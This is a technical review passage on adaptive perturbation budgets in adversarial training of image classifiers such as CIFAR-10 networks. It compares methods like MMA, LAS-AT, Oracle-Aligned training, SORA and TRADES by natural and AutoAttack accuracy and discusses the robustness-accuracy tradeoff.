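The follow-up uses a small network to set the budgets and describes the result as larger budgets for hard examples. But it trains that network to minimise the same adversarial loss as the classifier. A larger budget can only raise this loss, so training should push every budget down towards ε_min, and fastest where the loss rises most steeply with the budget. This is the opposite of what the paper describes. Neither paper is good evidence that vulnerable images should get larger budgets.

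### What each direction assumes

Almost all of these methods weaken the attack on vulnerable images:

| Method | What sets the attack | A vulnerable example gets | Range on CIFAR-10 (255ths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAAT (Balaji and colleagues) | Whether attacks succeed | A smaller budget | No stated cap |
| MMA (Ding and colleagues) | Distance to the nearest error | A smaller budget | Up to d_max (12 to 32) |
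| CAT (Cheng and colleagues) | Failed attacks so far | A smaller budget | 0 to 8 |
| Friendly training (Zhang and colleagues) | First misclassification | The same budget, fewer steps | Up to 8 |
| Vulnerability-aware, by lead | Lead of the correct class | A smaller budget | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Vulnerability-aware, by spread | Spread of the probabilities | Usually a smaller budget | 8 to 14.4 |
| Confidence ranking (Zhao and colleagues) | Rank within the batch | A smaller budget | 4 to 12 |
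| Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling (Mitkiy and colleagues) | Gradient, entropy and uncertainty | A larger budget | Not stated |

Giving larger budgets to robust examples has a different effect on training than giving them to vulnerable ones. If a robust image's loss rises by 0.05 for each 1/255 of budget and a vulnerable image's loss rises by 0.20, a fixed budget of 8/255 raises their losses by 0.4 and 1.6. Giving the robust image 12/255 and the vulnerable one 4/255 makes the increases nearly equal, at 0.6 and 0.8. Swapping those budgets makes them 0.2 and 2.4, so the vulnerable image dominates training.

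Giving vulnerable images larger budgets makes sense if the network can still learn to classify them robustly and only needs stronger perturbations to do so, provided the label stays correct throughout the larger region. Smaller budgets make sense if the network can't learn to classify those images robustly at the full budget, because they are ambiguous or because the network is too limited. However, smaller budgets can leave images vulnerable that could have become robust.

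Balaji and colleagues and Ding and colleagues adjust the budget in the same direction for different reasons. Balaji and colleagues want to avoid training for robustness that would reduce natural accuracy. Ding and colleagues want to keep increasing robustness by setting the target just beyond what the network can already withstand, so that the budget grows with the margin.

The evidence favours smaller budgets for vulnerable images. In the most direct test, Zhao and colleagues grouped images by confidence and changed the budget for one group at a time, although they used one-step training. Lee and Chung's work on unlearnable images also suggests that smaller budgets are better for vulnerable images.

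Some methods give vulnerable images more weight in the loss instead of changing their ε. In the vulnerability-aware comparison on WideResNet-34-10, three such methods scored 42.29%, 47.11% and 50.01% under AutoAttack, all below standard training's 51.92%. Under PGD, however, the first two beat standard training by more than 4 points.

### Letting a second network choose the attack

Jia and colleagues' LAS-AT replaces the hand-written rule with a second network, the strategy network. For each training image, it picks a budget, a step size and a number of steps from a list of options. PGD runs with those settings, and the classifier trains on the result. Picking from a list has no gradient, so the strategy network learns by reinforcement, trying different settings and making the ones that score well more likely.

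LAS-AT scores attack settings by how much the attack raises the classifier's loss and by how accurate the updated classifier is on clean and attacked images. If the score depended only on the loss, the strategy network could learn to choose the largest budget. *ASTrA* (2025) uses a similar strategy network for training without labels, where the classifier's loss depends on recognising different versions of the same image.

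Zhao and colleagues compare their method on ResNet-18 with LAS-AT combined with adversarial weight perturbation. The combination gets 82.92% natural and 49.46% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. It beats their method under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, though it uses ten attack steps instead of one. If the CIFAR-10 figures are comparable with Jia and colleagues' result for weight perturbation at a fixed 8/255, the learned strategy adds about 2 points of natural accuracy and almost no robustness.

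## How large can a budget be before training fails or labels stop being true?

Several of the methods above let the budget grow as the network becomes more robust, so the budget needs an upper limit. Adversarial training assumes that an altered image still belongs to its original class, which is false if the budget is large enough. Training can also fail at smaller budgets, for reasons unrelated to the labels.

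### At 128/255, every image can become the same grey

With a budget of 128/255, an attack can turn any image into the same grey square by setting every colour value to 128, since no value from 0 to 255 is more than 128 levels away. A classifier can give that square only one label. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes, so robust accuracy can't exceed 10%, which a network can reach by predicting the same class for every image.

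Many pictures turn grey sooner. If an image's values all lie between 60 and 200, a budget of 72/255 is enough.

Yu and colleagues could still train with a cap of 128/255 because their attack stops once the loss reaches ρ. With ρ = 1.5, raising the cap narrowed the gap between natural and robust accuracy up to a point, then made no difference. This suggests that most images reached ρ well before the cap. A few fell short even at 255/255, probably because the search failed. At that budget the attack could replace the image with a picture of something else, so a change that raises the loss that far almost certainly exists.

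### How far apart are the classes?

An attack can make two images identical without turning them grey. If no colour value differs by more than 54 levels between the images, changing each value by at most 27 levels in both images lets them meet halfway. If the images belong to different classes, no classifier can be robust on both at a budget of 27/255.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched for the closest pair of training images with different labels in each of four datasets. The table gives the ℓ∞ distance between the two images in each pair, converted to 255ths. Restricted ImageNet contains only some of ImageNet's classes.

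| Dataset | Usual budget, according to Yang and colleagues | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 27 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 23 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three bad examples, including a duplicated image with two different labels. Distances from test images to training images of other classes are slightly larger in all four datasets.

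Every budget in the table is below half the distance between classes, so the training labels don't conflict. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever the classes are this far apart. It picks the class of the nearest image, which works because an altered image stays closer to its original than to any image from another class. But this classifier requires every image that could occur, not just a training set, so the proof doesn't show how to train a robust one.

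These distances are large partly because of the norm. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest of 3,072 differences in pixel values, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot somewhere, even if both show frogs. Half the smallest distance is therefore a poor ceiling for the budget. Exceeding it slightly creates a conflict for only one pair of images, and a budget below it can still allow changes that make an image look like a different class, even if the result doesn't resemble any particular picture in the dataset.

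### People see a different digit long before that

On MNIST, a perturbation can change the true label even when it is much smaller than the distance between training digits with different labels. The closest such digits are 0.737 apart on the 0–1 pixel scale, but Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, often changed which digit people saw by altering pixels by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

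Their automated attack takes a test digit and looks for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They also made some of the changes by hand. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit.

| Budget | Automated attack succeeded (%) | Hand-made attack succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

They then tested a network whose robustness at 0.4 was certified for 87% of test digits. The network agreed with people on only 60% of the digits altered by the automated attack and 12% of those altered by the hand-made one. People still read 63% and 12% of these digits as before, so the agreement rates are close to what one would expect from a network that almost never changes its answer.

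Tramèr and colleagues use the term "excessive invariance" for cases where a perturbation changes an input's true class but not the network's prediction, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. The problem was worse in more robust networks, and even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 were more prone to it than undefended ones.

Giving each image its own budget doesn't fully solve this, because the direction of a change matters as well as its size. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, an ℓ2 change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird in place. A budget below 19 therefore excludes some noise that the network should ignore, while a larger one includes some changes that alter the correct label. A better measure of distance could avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one that always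 matches human labels is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

Excessive invariance is a particular risk for budgets set by loss. If a network still predicts "3" after the attack has turned a 3 into a 5, its loss stays low and the attack continues. Training then teaches the network to predict "3" for an even clearer 5, which raises the budget again. Only the cap stops this, and the loss doesn't indicate where the cap should be.

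### Where CIFAR-10 labels start to fail

Changes to CIFAR-10 images are hard to see at 8/255, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images no longer matched their labels even at that budget. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues judge that at 16/255 some attacked images look unchanged and others look partly like another class, while at 32/255 many visibly change class. Yu and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 still trained normally at 40/255, so successful training doesn't show that the labels are still correct.

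The limit also depends on the image. If an object is 20 levels brighter than its background, a budget of 10/255 can erase the difference, but a difference of 100 levels needs 50/255. Addepalli and colleagues found this pattern in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where low-contrast images changed class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. Contrast is easy to compute, so it could help set a cap for each image, but they used it only for evaluation.

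Whether an attack changes the true class also depends on the network being attacked. Attacks on ordinary networks mostly exploit patterns that people don't notice, but to fool a robust network, an attack has to change features that people use. With the same budget of 16/255, attacks therefore become more likely to change the true class as training makes the network more robust.

For benchmarks, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) sets the largest distortion at the point where the images confuse people or an adversarially trained model falls below 25% accuracy. By the accuracy criterion, 16/255 is close to the limit for small CIFAR-10 networks. The next table gives results from Addepalli and colleagues, who tested at 16/255 with GAMA-PGD, a stronger variant of PGD. Their AWP networks combine weight perturbation with TRADES.

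| Method | Training budget | Natural (%) | AutoAttack at 8/255 (%) | GAMA-PGD at 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 |
| Standard | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 |

Standard adversarial training at 16/255 at least improves robustness at 16/255. With TRADES and AWP, training at this larger budget makes the network worse on every measure, including robustness at 16/255. False labels alone can't easily explain this decline, because standard adversarial training uses the same labels.

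### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli and colleagues' method tries to train at 16/255 without forcing the original label on images that have changed class. "Oracle" is their word for a person who labels the altered image. Asking people during training would be too expensive, so the method uses two substitutes:

1. Train at 4/255 for the first quarter of the epochs, then raise the budget steadily so that it reaches 16/255 at the end.
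2. Below 12/255, assume that the labels still hold. Train the network to classify clean images correctly and to give the same prediction after an attack, as TRADES does.
3. From 12/255, alternate between two kinds of training step.
4. In one kind, run PGD at a reference budget of 16/255 or more, where the image may look like another class. Trim the change to the current budget, and train the network to predict a mixture of its answers on the clean image and on the more heavily altered one.
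5. In the other kind, penalise the attack for changing how the image looks, so that the original class should still hold. Train the network to give its clean prediction.

With δ̂ as the change at the reference budget, the target in step 4 is

$$\alpha f_\theta(x)+(1-\alpha)f_\theta(x+\hat{\delta})$$

In an invented example, the network gives a clean image a probability of 0.9 for frog and 0.1 for deer, and these become 0.2 and 0.8 at the reference budget. With α = 0.8, the target is 0.76 for frog and 0.24 for deer, which allows the network to give frog a lower probability than it did for the clean image. Cheng and colleagues' customized training also softens labels for larger perturbations, but it spreads the probability at random instead of moving it towards the class that the image has started to resemble.

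The penalty in step 5 uses LPIPS, which compares two images by a network's internal activations instead of their pixels. LPIPS could not distinguish the two kinds of attack when computed with a standard network, but it could with an adversarially trained one, so the method uses a weight-averaged copy of the network being trained.

The weak point is step 4, which uses the network's own prediction in place of the person's. If an attack fools the network while a person would still see a frog, the target includes part of the mistake as if it were correct.

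For the 16/255 test, Addepalli and colleagues prefer Square Attack and Ray-S, which don't use gradients and mostly leave the true class unchanged. They tried several training budgets for AWP and report the best.

| Network and training | Natural (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) | Square and Ray-S, 16/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AWP | 80.47 | 49.87 | 27.20 | 19.23 |
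| ResNet-18, Oracle-Aligned | 80.24 | 50.88 | 29.56 | 22.05 |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.36 | 56.17 | 30.87 | 23.11 |
| WideResNet-34-10, Oracle-Aligned | 85.32 | 58.04 | 35.31 | 26.57 |

Robust accuracy improves by 1 to 2 points at 8/255 and by 2 to 4 points at 16/255, with almost no loss of natural accuracy. Training takes about as long as with AWP. The AutoAttack figures at 16/255 are hard to interpret because a network should change its prediction on some of those images. This is much less of a problem for the Square and Ray-S figures, but they may be higher partly because attacks without gradients are weaker.

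The special treatment of labels accounts for less of the gain than the method's name suggests, as these results for ResNet-18 show:

| Version | Natural (%) | GAMA-PGD, 8/255 (%) | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 (%) | Square, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.24 | 51.40 | 22.73 | 31.16 |
| Without the LPIPS penalty | 78.47 | 50.60 | 24.05 | 31.37 |
| Without mixed targets | 79.29 | 50.60 | 23.65 | 31.23 |
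| Without either | 77.16 | 50.49 | 24.93 | 32.01 |

Without the two label-handling parts, the network is slightly more robust at 16/255, even under Square Attack, but its natural accuracy is 3.1 points lower. Plain AWP at 16/255 had 71.63% natural accuracy, so the rest of the recipe, which includes the gradual budget and larger weight perturbations, probably recovers more than the label handling does. Much of the damage at 16/255 therefore seems to come from the difficulty of training.

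### Why one-step training collapses

Adversarial training with a one-step attack fails at smaller budgets than training with a ten-step attack. The one-step attack needs one gradient computation per image instead of ten, but it risks the catastrophic overfitting that Zhao and colleagues studied, in which a model suddenly loses robustness to PGD while its accuracy under the one-step attack rises.

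Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, show what a collapsed network looks like. They trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the one-step attack at 8/255, then tested it at several budgets:

| Test budget | One-step attack (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17 | 0.19 |
| 5/255 | 91.33 | 0.04 |
| 9/255 | 58.07 | 0.04 |
| 13/255 | 49.33 | 0.07 |
| 17/255 | 41.18 | 0.04 |

This network does far better at a budget of 5/255 than at 3/255, although a robust network should do worse as the budget grows. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. The training attack always moves inputs about the same distance, so the network can lower its loss by classifying correctly at that distance while still making errors at smaller distances. PGD takes smaller steps and finds these errors.

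A larger budget makes the collapse more likely. One step relies on the gradient at the starting point, which becomes a worse guide as the step gets longer. Teymourian and colleagues compared four one-step methods designed to prevent the problem:

- ATAS gives images with large gradients a smaller step.
- MultiGrad computes gradients from three random starting points and changes only the values on which all three agree.
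- N-FGSM adds random noise of up to twice the budget before its step.
- SORA adjusts the step size to the shape of the loss.

The table gives accuracy under 10-step PGD on CIFAR-10, apparently with each network tested at its training budget. The last column is natural accuracy.

| Method | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 12/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) | Natural, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.53 | 41.91 | 12.08 | 8.86 | 83.89 |
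| MultiGrad | 66.49 | 43.33 | 36.65 | 0.00 | 74.87 |
| N-FGSM | 66.44 | 48.73 | 37.54 | 29.23 | 61.20 |
| SORA | 66.86 | 48.64 | 37.32 | 27.12 | 67.66 |

ATAS, MultiGrad, N-FGSM and SORA all work at 4/255 and 8/255, but ATAS fails from 12/255 and MultiGrad fails at 16/255. At 16/255, these two have higher natural accuracy than N-FGSM and SORA, so natural accuracy doesn't reveal the failure. N-FGSM is the most robust at 16/255, while SORA has 2.1 points lower PGD accuracy and 6.5 points higher natural accuracy. Since N-FGSM and SORA both train at 16/255, the collapse is a limit of particular attacks rather than of the budget itself.

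### Adapting the step is different from adapting the budget

SORA compares the loss gradient before and after the attack's step. If the loss rises in a straight line, the two gradients match and their agreement, v, is 1. If the loss curves over and starts to fall, v drops, which means the step was too long. The largest step for the next batch is

$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

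and it is 2ε if v is 1 or more. At ε = 16/255, an agreement of 0.9 allows the full 32/255, while 0.5 allows only 0.04, or about 10/255. Each colour value moves by a random amount between zero and this maximum, so the network can't rely on one fixed distance.

SAAT enlarges the budget when an image's loss is too low, whereas SORA shortens the step when a longer one would miss the worst point. SORA uses one maximum for the whole batch, which it estimates from earlier batches, and the trainer chooses ε.

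The distinction is less clear in practice because SORA doesn't clip its perturbations to ε. It starts from random noise of up to ε and then adds the step. At the full step size, about half of the colour values end up more than ε from the original, ignoring the limits of the colour scale, and a single value can move by 3ε. The same is true of N-FGSM.

SORA's step limit behaves much like a training budget. With ε at 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues tried limits of 1.5ε, 2ε and 2.5ε on CIFAR-10. As the limit rose, natural accuracy fell from 83.97% to 79.84% and then 75.87%, while PGD accuracy rose from 45.70% to 48.70% and then 49.36%. Adapting the step did little on this dataset, because the step stayed at its maximum after a few early batches. It mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, where removing the adaptation cut PGD accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%.

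None of these one-step methods checks whether the label is still true. For TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images of kidney cells, Teymourian and colleagues lowered ε to 3/255 by hand, partly to avoid changing the true class.

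## Do adaptive budgets improve the balance between natural and robust accuracy?

Most of the budget changes described so far raise either natural or robust accuracy and lower the other. Researchers disagree about why the two conflict, and the reason partly determines whether a better rule for setting ε could avoid this tradeoff.

### A problem where the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a simple problem in which no classifier can do very well on both. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has two kinds of feature:

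- One strong feature equals the class in 95% of examples and has the opposite sign in the other 5%.
- Many weak features are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is η for class +1 and −η for class −1.

Suppose there are 3,072 weak features and η is 0.054. Each feature has the right sign only about 52% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.018, so its expected value is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. The sign of the average therefore gives the right class more than 99% of the time.

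An attacker with a budget of 2η, or about 0.11, can move the mean of every weak feature from η to −η. The weak features then look just as they would in the other class. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.11 can't reverse it.

Among 1,000 clean examples from each class, 50 have a misleading strong feature and correct weak ones. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy makes 10 errors per 1,000. Even if all 10 are among those 50, it follows the strong feature in only 20% of them. After the attack, the other 950 examples have a correct strong feature and misleading weak ones, so they look like the 50 clean examples from the opposite class. The classifier again follows the strong feature 20% of the time and gets 190 right, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

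By the same count, a classifier with 98% natural accuracy can have at most 38% robust accuracy. The limit is 76% at 96% natural accuracy, and 95% at 95%. More data can't raise these limits, because they apply even to a classifier built from the exact probabilities.

### Boundary error and the TRADES weight

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

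$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Natural error, R_nat, is the share of clean examples that the network misclassifies. Boundary error, R_bdy, is the share that it classifies correctly but that an attack within the budget can make it misclassify. Boundary error therefore equals natural accuracy minus robust accuracy.

In one example, a classifier can avoid natural error or boundary error, but not both. The inputs are points on a line, and the correct class switches every ε. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attack can change every answer, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% natural error, but no attack can change its answer, so it has no boundary error and its robust error is only 50%.

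Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far the attack has moved the network's probabilities from their clean values. With two classes, if the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, the first term is 0.11. If an attack lowers that probability to 0.6, the KL term is 0.23. The total loss is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6.

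Raising β makes the network more robust and less accurate on clean images, with the budget unchanged. These are results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255:

| β | Natural (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | Boundary error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
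| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

As β increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of natural accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18.15 points and lowers natural accuracy by 4.30 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 0.97 points and lowers natural accuracy by 2.10.

### Could more data remove the conflict?

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes the tradeoff between natural and robust accuracy to limited data. It shows that in linear regression, adding perturbed examples can increase the error on unperturbed ones, even when every label is correct and a single linear model fits all the examples.

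A small invented case shows how this can happen. The true output equals the first of two features, which has a variance of 1. The second feature is irrelevant but has a variance of 4. A model with both weights at zero has a mean squared error of 1. Training it on one example in which both features and the output are 1 gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the smallest that fit the example. The error rises to 1.25 because the model now relies partly on the irrelevant feature. A second example with a different ratio between the features would determine both weights and bring the error to zero.

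The proposed remedy is robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels extra images and the robust network learns to match those labels on both the clean and the attacked versions. For linear regression without noise, this provably improves robustness without raising the error on clean inputs.

Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists when the classes are far enough apart. They attribute the tradeoff between natural and robust accuracy to the training methods, which they argue either fail to keep the network's output smooth around each image or do so only around training images.

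Distances within a dataset can't rule out a conflict like the one in the toy problem, though. In a sample of 50,000 examples from that problem, even the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some feature, while the attack can move each feature by only 0.11. The sample would look well separated, but the 19% limit would still apply.

The experiments give each side some support. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise natural accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it with the full datasets. A shortage of data alone doesn't easily explain that pattern. But in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*, 500,000 extra unlabelled images raised natural accuracy by 6.08 points and robust accuracy by 7.61 with the budget fixed at 8/255. Even with those images, raising the training budget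 to 9.6/255 improved robust accuracy but lowered natural accuracy by 1.54 points.

### The frontier test

To find out whether an adaptive method improves the balance, researchers can train the same network with the same recipe at several fixed budgets and test each one with the same attack. The accuracy frontier consists of the networks that no other in the set beats on both natural and robust accuracy. An adaptive method improves the balance only if its network lies beyond this frontier. Otherwise, it has only traded one kind of accuracy for the other, and a different fixed ε would have worked as well.

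The frontier also includes the straight line between any two of its networks, because one could choose between them at random for each image. With a fair coin toss, the expected natural accuracy would be halfway between theirs, and the robust accuracy would be at least halfway if the attacker couldn't see the toss.

Wang and colleagues come close to providing such a frontier by varying the budget used after the learning rate drops. The networks that finished training at 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255 are on it, but those that finished at 14/255 and 16/255 are not, because the 12/255 network has higher natural and robust accuracy than either.

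The 8/255 network has 83.50% natural and 49.89% AutoAttack accuracy, and the 10/255 network has 80.66% and 50.89%. Linear interpolation between them gives 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy at 81.90% natural accuracy. Dividing the learning rate by 1.5 instead of 10, with ε kept at 8/255, gave 81.90% and 50.81%. This is 0.36 points above the interpolated AutoAttack accuracy, without any change in the budget. The margin is small and would need repeated runs to confirm.

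The recipe has to match because other settings can matter more than the budget. Weight decay alone changed PGD accuracy by 7 points in Pang and colleagues' tests. An early frontier didn't control for such differences. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) fitted a curve to 18 ImageNet networks of different designs, relating accuracy to the size of the change needed to fool them:

$$\text{distance}=0.01\times\big[8.5+4.3\ln(1-\text{accuracy})\big]$$

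The distance is 0.046 at 60% accuracy and 0.016 at 80%. The curve shows which combinations of accuracy and distance existing networks reached, but it can't separate the effect of training from that of network design.

### What each method gains and loses

The table below compares each method with its own baseline at the best checkpoint. The figures for the loss-set attack (SAAT) come from Yu and colleagues, the ReBAT++ figures from Wang and colleagues, and the friendly training figures from Pang and colleagues' retest. For comparison, the first row shows a plain increase in the fixed budget.

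The last column weights all errors equally. If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, overall accuracy is (1 − q) times natural accuracy plus q times robust accuracy. SAAT loses 5.65 points of natural accuracy and gains 0.63 points of robust accuracy, so overall accuracy is unchanged when q is 5.65 ÷ 6.28, or 90%.

| Method and baseline | Natural (points) | AutoAttack (points) | Better overall if the attacked share is |
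|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 9.6/255, against fixed 8/255 | −1.25 | +1.01 | Above 55% |
| Loss-set attack, against standard training | −5.65 | +0.63 | Above 90% |
| Loss-set attack with weight perturbation, against weight perturbation | −1.98 | +0.71 | Above 74% |
| ReBAT++, against ReBAT | −3.15 | +0.36 | Above 90% |
| Friendly training, against full attacks | +4.00 | −1.91 | Below 68% |
| Max-margin training, against standard training | +0.08 | −7.40 | Below 1% |
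| Budgets from the network's confidence, against standard training | −0.32 | +2.01 | Above 14% |
| Oracle-Aligned training, against weight perturbation | −0.23 | +1.01 | Above 19% |
| 10-epoch ramp for XCiT-S12, against no ramp | +0.30 | +0.66 | Any |

Simply increasing ε lowers natural accuracy by 1.2 points for each point of robust accuracy gained. The loss-set attack lowers it by 9.0 points, or 2.8 with weight perturbation, and ReBAT++ lowers it by 8.8. These rates are only a rough guide because the networks differ, but they provide no evidence that the loss-set attack or ReBAT++ goes beyond the frontier between natural and robust accuracy.

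Zhang and colleagues presented friendly training as evidence that robustness needn't reduce natural accuracy, but retests by Pang and colleagues and by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that it reduced robustness. In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues measured a gain of 3.11 points in natural accuracy and a loss of 1.00 point in robust accuracy on ResNet-18, and a gain of 1.90 and a loss of 0.98 on a WideResNet. These trade-offs may be reasonable for someone who expects few attacks. However, fixed budgets below 8/255 should also raise natural accuracy and lower robustness, so friendly training would have to be compared with them to show that it improves the balance.

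The evidence for going beyond the frontier is strongest for confidence-based budgets and Oracle-Aligned training. The comparison for Oracle-Aligned training is closer to a test of the frontier, because Addepalli and colleagues tried several training budgets for the weight-perturbation baseline. But Oracle-Aligned training also changes the labels and the weight perturbation, so the gain may not come from the budget.

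The network trained with confidence-based budgets has 83.78% natural accuracy and 49.96% accuracy under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues got 83.50% and 49.89% from a similar network with a fixed budget of 8/255 by averaging its weights over training. Confidence-based budgets may well help, but weight averaging is simpler and gives almost the same result.

The clearest exception is when training at the full budget fails from the start. In Ngnawé and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, gradually increasing the budget sometimes raised both natural and robust accuracy by tens of percentage points.

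### Why gains under PGD can vanish under AutoAttack

PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, which can rise a lot without changing the network's answer. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a score of 2 and the other nine a score of 0, and that an attack can make one of two changes:

| | Raise all nine wrong scores to 1.5 | Raise one wrong score to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.15 | 0.27 |
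| Cross-entropy loss | 1.87 | 1.32 |
| Answer | Right | Wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy makes the first change and fails, while one that targets a single wrong class makes the second and succeeds. AutoAttack targets nine wrong classes in turn, so it finds errors of this kind that PGD can miss.

Croce and Hein's tests of max-margin training (MMA) fit this explanation. The table compares the MMA network with Mądry and colleagues' network at 8/255. The two middle columns show results for the same self-adjusting PGD with different losses.

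| Network | Natural (%) | Originally reported (%) | Cross-entropy (%) | Targeted loss (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.04 |
| MMA | 84.36 | 47.18 | 50.12 | 41.74 | 41.44 |

In the original reports, MMA was slightly more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network, but under AutoAttack it is 2.60 points less robust, and its natural accuracy is 2.78 points lower. With the loss that ignores the scale of the scores, switching from an untargeted to a targeted attack lowers MMA's accuracy by 8.52 points, compared with 1.75 for Mądry and colleagues' network. Vanishing gradients are an unlikely cause, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, leaves MMA with 55.53% accuracy.

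Methods that reweight training images can fail more dramatically. GAIRAT gives more weight to images that PGD fools in fewer steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared it on ResNet-18 with their own method, MAIL, which sets the weights from the network's probabilities:

| Training | Natural (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | C&W (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.86 | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
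| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| MAIL | 84.52 | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.89 | 50.60 |

A method's gain in robust accuracy under PGD is a poor guide to its gain under AutoAttack, or even to whether it gains at all. GAIRAT gains 5.90 points under PGD but loses 11.55 under AutoAttack. MAIL gains 6.34 under PGD but loses 0.68 under AutoAttack. MAIL combined with TRADES gains only 1.02 under PGD but 2.50 under AutoAttack, and it loses 2.16 points of natural accuracy.

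GAIRAT struggles partly because the number of PGD steps needed to fool the network is a poor measure of an image's vulnerability. In one example, PGD failed to fool the network in 50 steps, while a version with momentum and better step sizes succeeded after about 15. GAIRAT would treat such an image as safe and give it little weight.

Nobody appears to have published an AutoAttack result for instance adaptive training (IAAT). Balaji and colleagues describe its loss of robustness as marginal, but they base this mainly on results against PGD and attacks transferred from other networks.

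High natural accuracy combined with high robust accuracy under PGD should raise doubts about the robust accuracy. Of the networks without random components that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, nine had natural accuracy above 89%. Eight of them lost between 15 and 40 points of their reported robust accuracy. The ninth, which was trained on additional data, lost only 3 points.

Five of the eight ended up with 90% to 93% natural accuracy and 27% to 37% robust accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES gets 89.56% natural and 37.71% robust accuracy at β = 0.2, and 91.31% and 26.53% at β = 0.1. The designs and attacks differ, but most of the apparent improvement in the trade-off resembles the effect of lowering β.

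### What one test budget hides

Two networks can have similar robust accuracy at 8/255 but differ widely at larger perturbations and on clean images. In Ding and colleagues' tests, networks trained at fixed budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 had robust accuracies of 46.47% and 46.09% at 8/255. The network trained at 16/255 was 10.40 points more accurate at 16/255 but 16.28 points less accurate on clean images.

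Testing at a single budget can also hide gains in robustness. As Yu and colleagues raised the cap and target loss in SAAT, robust accuracy at 8/255 first rose and then fell. They suggest that the networks had instead gained robustness at larger budgets. If so, a test at 8/255 understates the robustness of networks trained with large caps, though only AutoAttack results at the larger budgets could confirm this.

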